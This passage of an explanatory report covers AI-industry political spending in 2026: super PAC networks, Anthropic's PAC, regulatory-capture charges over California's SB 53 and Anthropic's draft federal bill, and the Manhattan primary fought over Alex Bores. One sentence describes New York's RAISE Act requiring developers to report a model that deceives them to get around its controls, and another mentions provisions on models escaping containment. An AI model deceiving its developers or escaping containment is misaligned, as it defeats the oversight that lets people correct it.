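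The network usually supports candidates rather than opposing them. According to the tracker's pages on Jobs and Democracy and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), the two committees spent money on 16 federal candidates and supported 13 of them. Opposing the other three cost about $1.4 million, or 5 percent of the total. More than half of the total, $15 million, went to supporting Bores. The committees spent less on each Republican, with the largest sums being $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz in Texas and $1 million for Celeste Maloy in Utah.

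In July, Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, many more than this list includes. The federal filings leave out state contests and issue ads, which don't ask for votes, so the full list may be longer. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that month on a $15 million campaign to build conservative support for AI safeguards. The campaign was meant to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, but Defending Our Values spent only $7.9 million in the whole election cycle. The nonprofit may have spent the rest on issue ads, which the filings would not show, or it may not have spent it.

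### Anthropic's employee-funded PAC

Anthropic also has a conventional corporate PAC. AnthroPAC registered with the FEC on April 3, 2026, and raises voluntary donations from employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reports that a board with members from both parties oversees it.

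AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October and has reported giving candidates $198,250. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) lists 81 recipients, 43 Republicans and 38 Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican senator. The PAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that run House and Senate campaigns.

Much like other companies' PACs, AnthroPAC gives small sums to sitting members of both parties, which is a way to get a hearing in Washington whoever wins. It gave nothing to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel, the candidates who received the most in personal donations from Anthropic's staff. Those employees seem to donate to change who sits in Congress.

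### Four groups under one label

Gage writes that trackers sort AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and warns that the "pro-safety" label hides a real division within that group. The "pro-safety" groups had spent $44.4 million by November 6, about three fifths of it by Public First's super PACs.

Dream NYC and You Can Push Back supported Bores, and Gage counts them as Public First's allies. Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, launched You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by late June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. The $790,000 from Anthropic's staff appears to come from one machine learning researcher, Daniel Ziegler, whose name is written two ways in the filings. A government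 accountability group said that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, started Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. Its money comes from technology workers, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The unions include the American Federation of Teachers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000. Another backer, John O'Farrell, is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The group reportedly had about $5 million at its launch, but Axios found that it held less than $400,000 at the end of June. It had spent $285,000 on Bores, so most of the $5 million must have been promises or money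 held elsewhere.

Tomorrow Together launched in September. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. According to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), the group believes voters are angrier about AI than either party realizes, so it put $4 million into trying to defeat four House Republicans whom it accused of siding with the AI industry. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent another $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Gage names the group's leaders but not its donors, and describes the backers of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance jointly as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party donors.

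Gage calls these two groups "AI populists". In her account, Public First's side believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so both parties must take responsibility for the issue. The populists think the problem is who controls the technology, and they want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. So Public First spends money on sympathetic Republicans, while Tomorrow Together targeted only Republicans. Guardrails Alliance is a little less partisan, since its targets included Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The two approaches conflicted in Ohio and Michigan, where AnthroPAC gave $2,500 each to Husted and Representative Tom Barrett, and Tomorrow Together spent heavily to unseat both.

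They also differ over the industry's money. Guardrails Alliance wants to make "AI money politically toxic", and Thomas says it has no large corporate donors. Taken literally, that goal would count against any candidate Public First helps, because Anthropic, which funds Public First, is one of the largest AI companies. Thomas distinguishes people who build AI, who she says want guardrails, from people who profit from it. But many AI researchers own shares in their employers, so they belong to both groups. The rivalry has been mild so far, and Guardrails Alliance and Public First supported the same candidate in the New York primary.

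## Do safety-minded companies seek rules that favor themselves?

Some of Anthropic's opponents say it calls for stricter AI rules to hurt its competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve a regulated company or industry at the public's expense. In a classic example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years, as the conservative commentator Erick Erickson recalls in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

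The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its standard form in 1971. In his model, established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because those rules keep newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, successfully lobbying against a good law counts as capture, but lobbying for one does not.

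Evidence of regulatory capture could include a rule that costs the sponsor's rivals more than it costs the sponsor, an exemption that fits the sponsor, or support that ends once the rule starts to constrain the sponsor. None of these would prove capture, because a rule that helps its sponsor can also help the public. A law requiring every factory to filter its smoke gives an advantage to a factory that already does, but it also gives the neighbors cleaner air.

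### The accusation

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle*. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

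Sacks didn't explain how the strategy would work, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic, which makes the public want rules. Complying with rules has fixed costs, which burden small firms most, as Andreessen Horowitz has long argued. Anthropic already employs people to write safety policies, so a law requiring them would cost it very little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues much the same thing in early 2024, saying that a large company may want the law to codify its existing practices because it then avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

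Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, added that safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He is right that California's rules could affect the whole country, since a developer will probably follow them everywhere.

The accusers have interests of their own, though that doesn't make their accusations false. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of Silicon Valley. It asked the same about Anthropic, which was voicing fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

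### What Amodei and Hoffman answered

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us" (Amodei, 2025). This is a good answer for most startups, since they build products on someone else's model. It doesn't cover the few that train their own large models and compete with Anthropic.

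Amodei also said that Anthropic would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws, and that it had backed a California law only because Congress was moving too slowly. The company had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so had the Senate, which rejected it 99–1.

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely. He vouched for Anthropic's character but didn't address whether the rules it wanted would help the company.

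### A test on California's SB 53

Anthropic had backed SB 53, which California enacted on September 29, 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law relies mainly on transparency, which is meant to build the evidence for any later rules.

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) divides the duties as follows.

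| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Frontier developer with more than $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as its intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
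| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model still has to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, although Amodei described the law as exempting every company below that revenue. A startup that doesn't train a frontier model has no duties under the law, so it is hard to see how SB 53 could damage the "startup ecosystem" that Sacks had in mind.

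The exemption doesn't favor Anthropic either. The company says it proposed an early version of the revenue threshold, but its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025, 14 times the cutoff, so the rules still apply to it.

Compliance costs are probably small. The law doesn't require particular tests or limit what a developer may release, and a developer can satisfy the reporting rules with the "system card" that many labs already publish alongside a new model. If compliance took ten full-time employees who cost $500,000 each, the $5 million total would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.07 percent for Anthropic at its October 2025 pace. The fixed cost would therefore weigh more heavily on the smaller companies covered, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The penalties are also small, since the maximum fine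 for one violation equals about 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that pace.

SB 53 does give Anthropic one advantage. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reported too little. Anthropic had published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A few months later, one of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried that such announcements "essentially set the agenda for regulation", and SB 53 then made such frameworks mandatory. The law therefore requires less change from companies that already worked as Anthropic did than from large rivals that disclosed less. That meets the first part of the two-part definition of capture, though only weakly. The second part requires that the law harm the public, and more disclosure by lax developers doesn't obviously do that.

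Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. The lack of support from other large developers suggests that the law was not designed to protect the biggest AI companies.

### Support for rules that bind

Anthropic gave up little by supporting a mild law, so its conduct on tougher ones is more revealing. Lansing (2026) argues in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company backs only the bills it prefers, citing SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lansing says Anthropic opposed that bill.

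Calling Anthropic "opposed" to the bill is a little too simple. It asked for changes in July 2024, and after legislators made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. However, it never endorsed the bill, and its requested changes had included removing the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Lansing's argument still holds, because Anthropic gave weaker support to the bill that would have constrained it more.

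Better evidence came in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill included the blocking power that the company had called for in July. It would apply to models that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. But the power would be hard to use, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to weigh how much a blocking order would harm the developer.

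*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Both require outside evaluators to examine developers for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A lawyer Hashim quotes predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

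Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the use of AI to automate AI research, but still concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wants passed. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and the state's SB 53 does use the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. He argued that the power to block models is so large that it needs a guard against abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He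 promised to revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz replies that occupational-safety law, one of Cimino's comparisons, deals with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He concludes that the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterward.

The draft does count against Anthropic, but it doesn't support Sacks's version of the charge. Sacks said the company wanted burdensome rules that would crush small competitors, while the draft's critics say Anthropic wanted light rules that would spare it.

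### The same test for preemption and chips

By these tests, preemption favors its sponsors more than SB 53 favors Anthropic. The main duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall on the largest developers, so those companies would save the most if Congress overrode the laws without replacing them. OpenAI, whose president helps fund Leading the Future, is one of them. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 would have exempted the entire industry, since it came with no federal standard.

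If its supporters are right about the patchwork of state laws and the race with China, federal preemption serves the public and isn't regulatory capture, no matter how much money it saves its sponsors. Leading the Future says it wants a national law, and the fair test of that is whether it supports a federal bill that would place costly duties on its own donors. Anthropic's draft deserves the same scrutiny because it would also have preempted state laws, replacing them with a federal standard that safety advocates considered too weak.

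Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports best fits the pattern of self-interest. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company asked the White House to tighten the limits in March 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* calls them a crucial next step. Chipmakers lose their Chinese customers under the limits, but Anthropic buys advanced chips and doesn't sell them, so it loses no chip sales. It also faces weaker competition because the limits leave Chinese AI developers short of computing power.

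According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models*, Amodei has also asked the government to crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. That would protect Anthropic's products from being copied cheaply. He denied wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and said all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing.

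Amodei's defense is that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue by doing so, though he didn't say how much. He also noted that the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley share his view of chip exports, so a person can hold it without owning an AI company. Anthropic would benefit from chip export controls whether or not they are good for national security, so the benefit is poor evidence of why the company wants them.

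### Both sides as corporate money

Many critics on the left see less difference between the two camps than the camps do. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lansing writes that Anthropic doesn't want regulation "taken out of its own hands". On this view, Leading the Future and Public First both channel AI wealth into politics, and voters who choose between them are only deciding which companies write the rules.

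The critics are right about where much of the money comes from, but the networks want different laws, and one of them could be right even if both have corporate donors. Some conservatives have similar suspicions. In a column that also appeared in The Patriot Post as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erickson objects to the idea that AI companies need relief from antitrust law, and says its purpose is to form "a cartel". An agreement among leading labs to slow down could both make the world safer and protect the labs' profits.

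### What researchers have found

Research on capture in AI policy is young, and the best-known study predates the super PACs. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of policy experts, most of them American, in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews were anonymous, which probably made people franker, but readers can't tell who said what.

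Most of these experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that it mattered. One said that developers weren't trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet managed to commercialize their products. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The second reason has grown stronger since then, but the first no longer holds, because Anthropic's revenue pace rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025.

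The experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13). Only four considered donations and gifts important, but much changed in the next two years. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles for sparing the industry was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Leading the Future makes these arguments more than Anthropic does, but the study groups Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together as "Big AI".

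The figure of 249 is weak evidence of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They picked the first 25 articles from stories they had collected about the problem. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, so they predate both super PAC networks. Identifying capture also takes a lot of judgment. Two people labeled each article separately, and their labels matched exactly on only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed them.

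Other work is more theoretical. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. If that pattern holds, the wording and enforcement of laws like SB 53 may matter more than who supported them.

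### Motives

Sacks accused Anthropic of acting strategically, which is a claim about its intent. Anthropic's support for SB 53 can't confirm that claim, because a company would have supported the law whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to burden its rivals. Outsiders also can't tell whether Leading the Future's donors are worried about startups in general or about the ones they own.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 offers some evidence against the charge. According to Lansing, who quotes the filing, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance burdens and slow its growth "relative to competitors". Securities law punishes false statements in such filings. But companies use these risk warnings to list everything that might go wrong for them, and they have no reason to add that a rule might hurt other companies more.

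The draft bill has at least three plausible explanations, which could all be partly true. Hashim thinks a hostile administration had made Anthropic anxious to protect itself from government power. Mowshowitz suspects the company put its business first. Cimino's account implies a compromise, since he noted that some members of Congress won't pass a bill unless it limits regulation.

Most of the evidence that would help settle these questions is private. Lobbying reports don't show what a company asked for, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The public learned the wording of Anthropic's draft only because someone gave it to a reporter.

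## What happened when both sides fought over one seat?

The two super PAC networks spent millions against each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District on June 23, 2026. The district covers roughly the part of Manhattan between 14th and 110th Streets and is so solidly Democratic that the primary in effect chooses its representative. Jerrold Nadler, in the House since 1992, was retiring. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator running to succeed him, and Public First supported Bores. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

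### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a computer engineer, represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly. He had worked for the data company Palantir and says he quit over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2025 he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

In his memo introducing the bill, Bores said AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill also barred developers from releasing models they judged too dangerous. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes what happened to each part.

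| Subject | Earlier versions of the bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required of developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | Required at first, then dropped by legislators | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Included at first, then dropped by legislators | Not included |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the developer found an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
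| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Small models trained to mimic large ones | Covered | Not covered |

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and Bores compromised. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, and the legislature then passed amendments that took much of their wording from SB 53. She signed those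 on March 27, 2026.

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the most important loss, because it was the only part of the bill that limited what a developer could do with a finished model. Even so, a developer could have avoided the ban by deciding for itself that the risk was reasonable.

The final law is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It gives developers less time to report an incident than the 15 days California allows. It also makes large developers register every two years and share the cost of the state office that oversees them, and that office may add reporting requirements later. Even when no one is injured, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

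The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The public won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized totals.

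### Why Leading the Future chose him

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. Its leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). By the end of January, the super PAC had entered only one other congressional race, in Texas, where it supported a candidate.

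Bores was an obvious target for a group that wanted to discourage state AI laws. He had got one through a large state's legislature, and he promised to regulate AI in Congress too. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) quotes Alyssa Cass, a strategist for his campaign, as saying the network wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would lead to "complete political destruction". The supporter's post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes the campaign's claim that the network's founders publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him and pledged $10 million to defeat him.

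A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that the group wanted a national framework. The spokesperson also blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war. But in this race, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, began advertising against Bores in December 2025, two months before Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, makes a better case for blaming Anthropic. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's earlier work on state AI laws. His group lobbied against SB 53, so he isn't neutral.

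### What the ads said

Think Big's first ad, which cost nearly $120,000, attacked Bores's support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Its next ad, in January, was about Palantir and said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. His campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad "false and defamatory", but Think Big stood by it, City & State (2026) reported.

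Think Big probably changed the subject because an ad about the RAISE Act might have won Bores votes. In a June 2025 poll, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the law. A link to ICE was far more damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary.

Bores answered that he had left Palantir on principle and that the people attacking him had profited from the same contract. The charge of hypocrisy fits Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who donated to the network. But *Consider supporting Alex Bores* goes too far when it calls the attacker "a PAC sponsored by Palantir", because Lonsdale's money went to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

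By June the ads were hard to avoid. During one televised debate, a commercial break cut Bores off as he tried to answer an attack, and three of the five commercials that followed were about him, according to Fortune (2026). The attack ad, from Think Big, said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. One of the two supportive ads presented him as a champion of the working class. In the other, a robotic voice said it was an AI super PAC, funded by Trump's biggest donors and built to destroy Alex Bores. Going by Fortune's descriptions, only this ad mentioned AI, and it did so to discredit his attackers. The AI industry and its critics were both paying for many ads that told voters little about AI policy.

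### Counting the money

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, count only the two main networks. A Politico tally cited in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) also includes Chris Larsen's super PAC. Rogelberg counts all the AI super PACs that favor regulation.

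| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |
| Politico, cited by City & State | About $8 million | About $18 million | About $26 million |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

All the AI money against Bores came from Leading the Future's network, so the sources that give a figure for it nearly agree. The larger totals include money from Public First's allies. Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance also supported Bores.

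The gap between Sledge's and Stan's totals is harder to explain, because both count the same two networks. They may have treated late or amended reports differently. Even by Sledge's lower total, Public First must have outspent Leading the Future by about $5 million.

Leading the Future's spokesperson told Janssen that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million on Bores through "5 dark-money super PACs". Readers could confuse this figure with Sledge's, which is nearly the same, but it covers only the spending in Bores's favor. The "dark money" label is partly right, since Public First's super PACs name their donors but get most of their money from a nonprofit that doesn't.

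None of these totals includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher. With that money included, about $18 million went toward promoting Lasher or attacking his closest rival, compared with $19 million for Bores.

### The result

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, with 98 percent of ballot scanners reporting. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, received 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 percent, and George Conway, a prominent critic of President Trump, 6 percent.

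Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him in February, and so did Hochul, his former boss. City & State describes the contest as one between the West Side, Lasher's base, and the East Side. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who endorsed candidates in the city's other competitive House primaries, stayed out of this one.

Polls can't show how the ads affected the race. As of April, Bores, Conway, Lasher and Schlossberg led the field in polls, fundraising and local media attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). The attack ads had been running for about four months by then, so those polls don't provide a baseline. Measuring the ads' effect would require polls from before December 2025, when few voters outside Bores's Assembly district had much reason to know him. Rogelberg reports that observers correctly expected Lasher to win, but a forecast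 made late in the race already reflects any effect the ads had.

### Did the attack work?

Leading the Future can point out that its target, Bores, lost. The margin was four points, so he would have won if a little more than 2 percent of voters had switched to him from Lasher. The group's $8 million campaign, Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's $10 million could each have moved that many people, and the result doesn't show which of them did.

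The network gained little on policy from the result, however. Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, and no AI group had spent heavily to elect him. He told the "two big AI companies" on election night that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you". Spending $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another was a poor use of money unless the network cared a great deal about which of them it faced. It may have, because Bores understood the technology, had written an AI law and wanted to write more, so he could have done more than a legislator who simply votes for such bills. Kovacevich thinks Public First spent so much because it wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

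The attack may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Kovacevich described the networks' spending as partly "sending a signal", and Bores warned that it would deter lawmakers elsewhere. But Public First's response made the signal much less clear. A legislator watching the race would have learned that writing an AI safety law can attract $8 million in attacks and $19 million in support. Brad Carson of Public First had told NOTUS that the network wanted to show candidates they needn't fear that "the Death Star" would come for them. Bores's defeat despite that support weakens the assurance, and a cautious politician might decide it was safer to leave AI alone.

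Others think the attacks mostly helped Bores. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the industry, argued on the day of the announcement that they would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. Brown and colleagues write that he became "a nationally recognized cautionary tale", and few second-term state legislators get that kind of attention. He also finished far ahead of Schlossberg and Conway, who were much better known when the race began. The attacks are a plausible explanation for his fame but a weaker one for his votes, because $19 million in friendly advertising would have raised almost anyone's profile. Still, the attacks helped bring about that advertising, since Public First would have had much less reason to spend $15 million on Bores if nobody had been attacking him.

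The AI money may also have made little difference, and Manhattan politics may have decided the race. Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers, but the effects of the two sides' spending may have come closer to canceling out, because each additional ad usually does less than the one before and viewers had seen a great many. AI may not have mattered much to voters either. In a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Voters in this district, though, had heard far more about AI super PACs than most Americans.

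The local explanation is the most convincing of these, because it explains why Lasher won as well as why Bores lost. Lasher had a base on the West Side and the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and a billionaire former mayor. He also held similar views on AI, so voters who wanted regulation did not have to choose Bores. The AI money still affected how close Bores came, and it turned a Manhattan primary into a national story about the industry. Sledge suggests that the race pushed the industry to "step away from the limelight" for the rest of the campaign.

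## Did the money change who won in 2026?

The Manhattan primary was unusual because both networks spent heavily on a competitive race. In most of the other races they entered, AI super PACs backed candidates who were already favored to win. Favorites often win whether or not a committee's ads persuade anyone, so the win rate of a committee that backs them is weak evidence of its influence.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, shows how misleading a win rate can be. After the midterms, its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026), who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs its tracker of crypto and AI money, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, about as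 many as it would have won by picking candidates at random. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counts 44 competitive contests that crypto and AI super PACs entered and 105 whose outcome was never in doubt. White classes a general-election race as competitive if the nonpartisan Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party in late October, and a primary as competitive if the polls were close. The competitive contests received 72 percent of the money and the safe ones 18 percent. The small sums spent in safe races can't have changed who won, though they may well buy goodwill. White thinks they reward friendly politicians and pad the super PACs' win rate.

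### How the two AI networks did

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Gage writes that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered, and names three. Three losses in 50 races would still be a success rate of 94 percent, though any primary losses would lower that figure.

The table lists both networks' main spending on candidates who reached the general election. The amounts come mostly from White's tracker and race-by-race results.

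| Candidate | Race | Network | Money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for | $5.2 million, partly in her primary runoff | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for | $509,000, in her primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for | Less than $1 million | Won |
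| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First, for | $857,000 | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Public First, for | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First, for | $960,000, in his primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First, for | $263,000, in his primary | Won |
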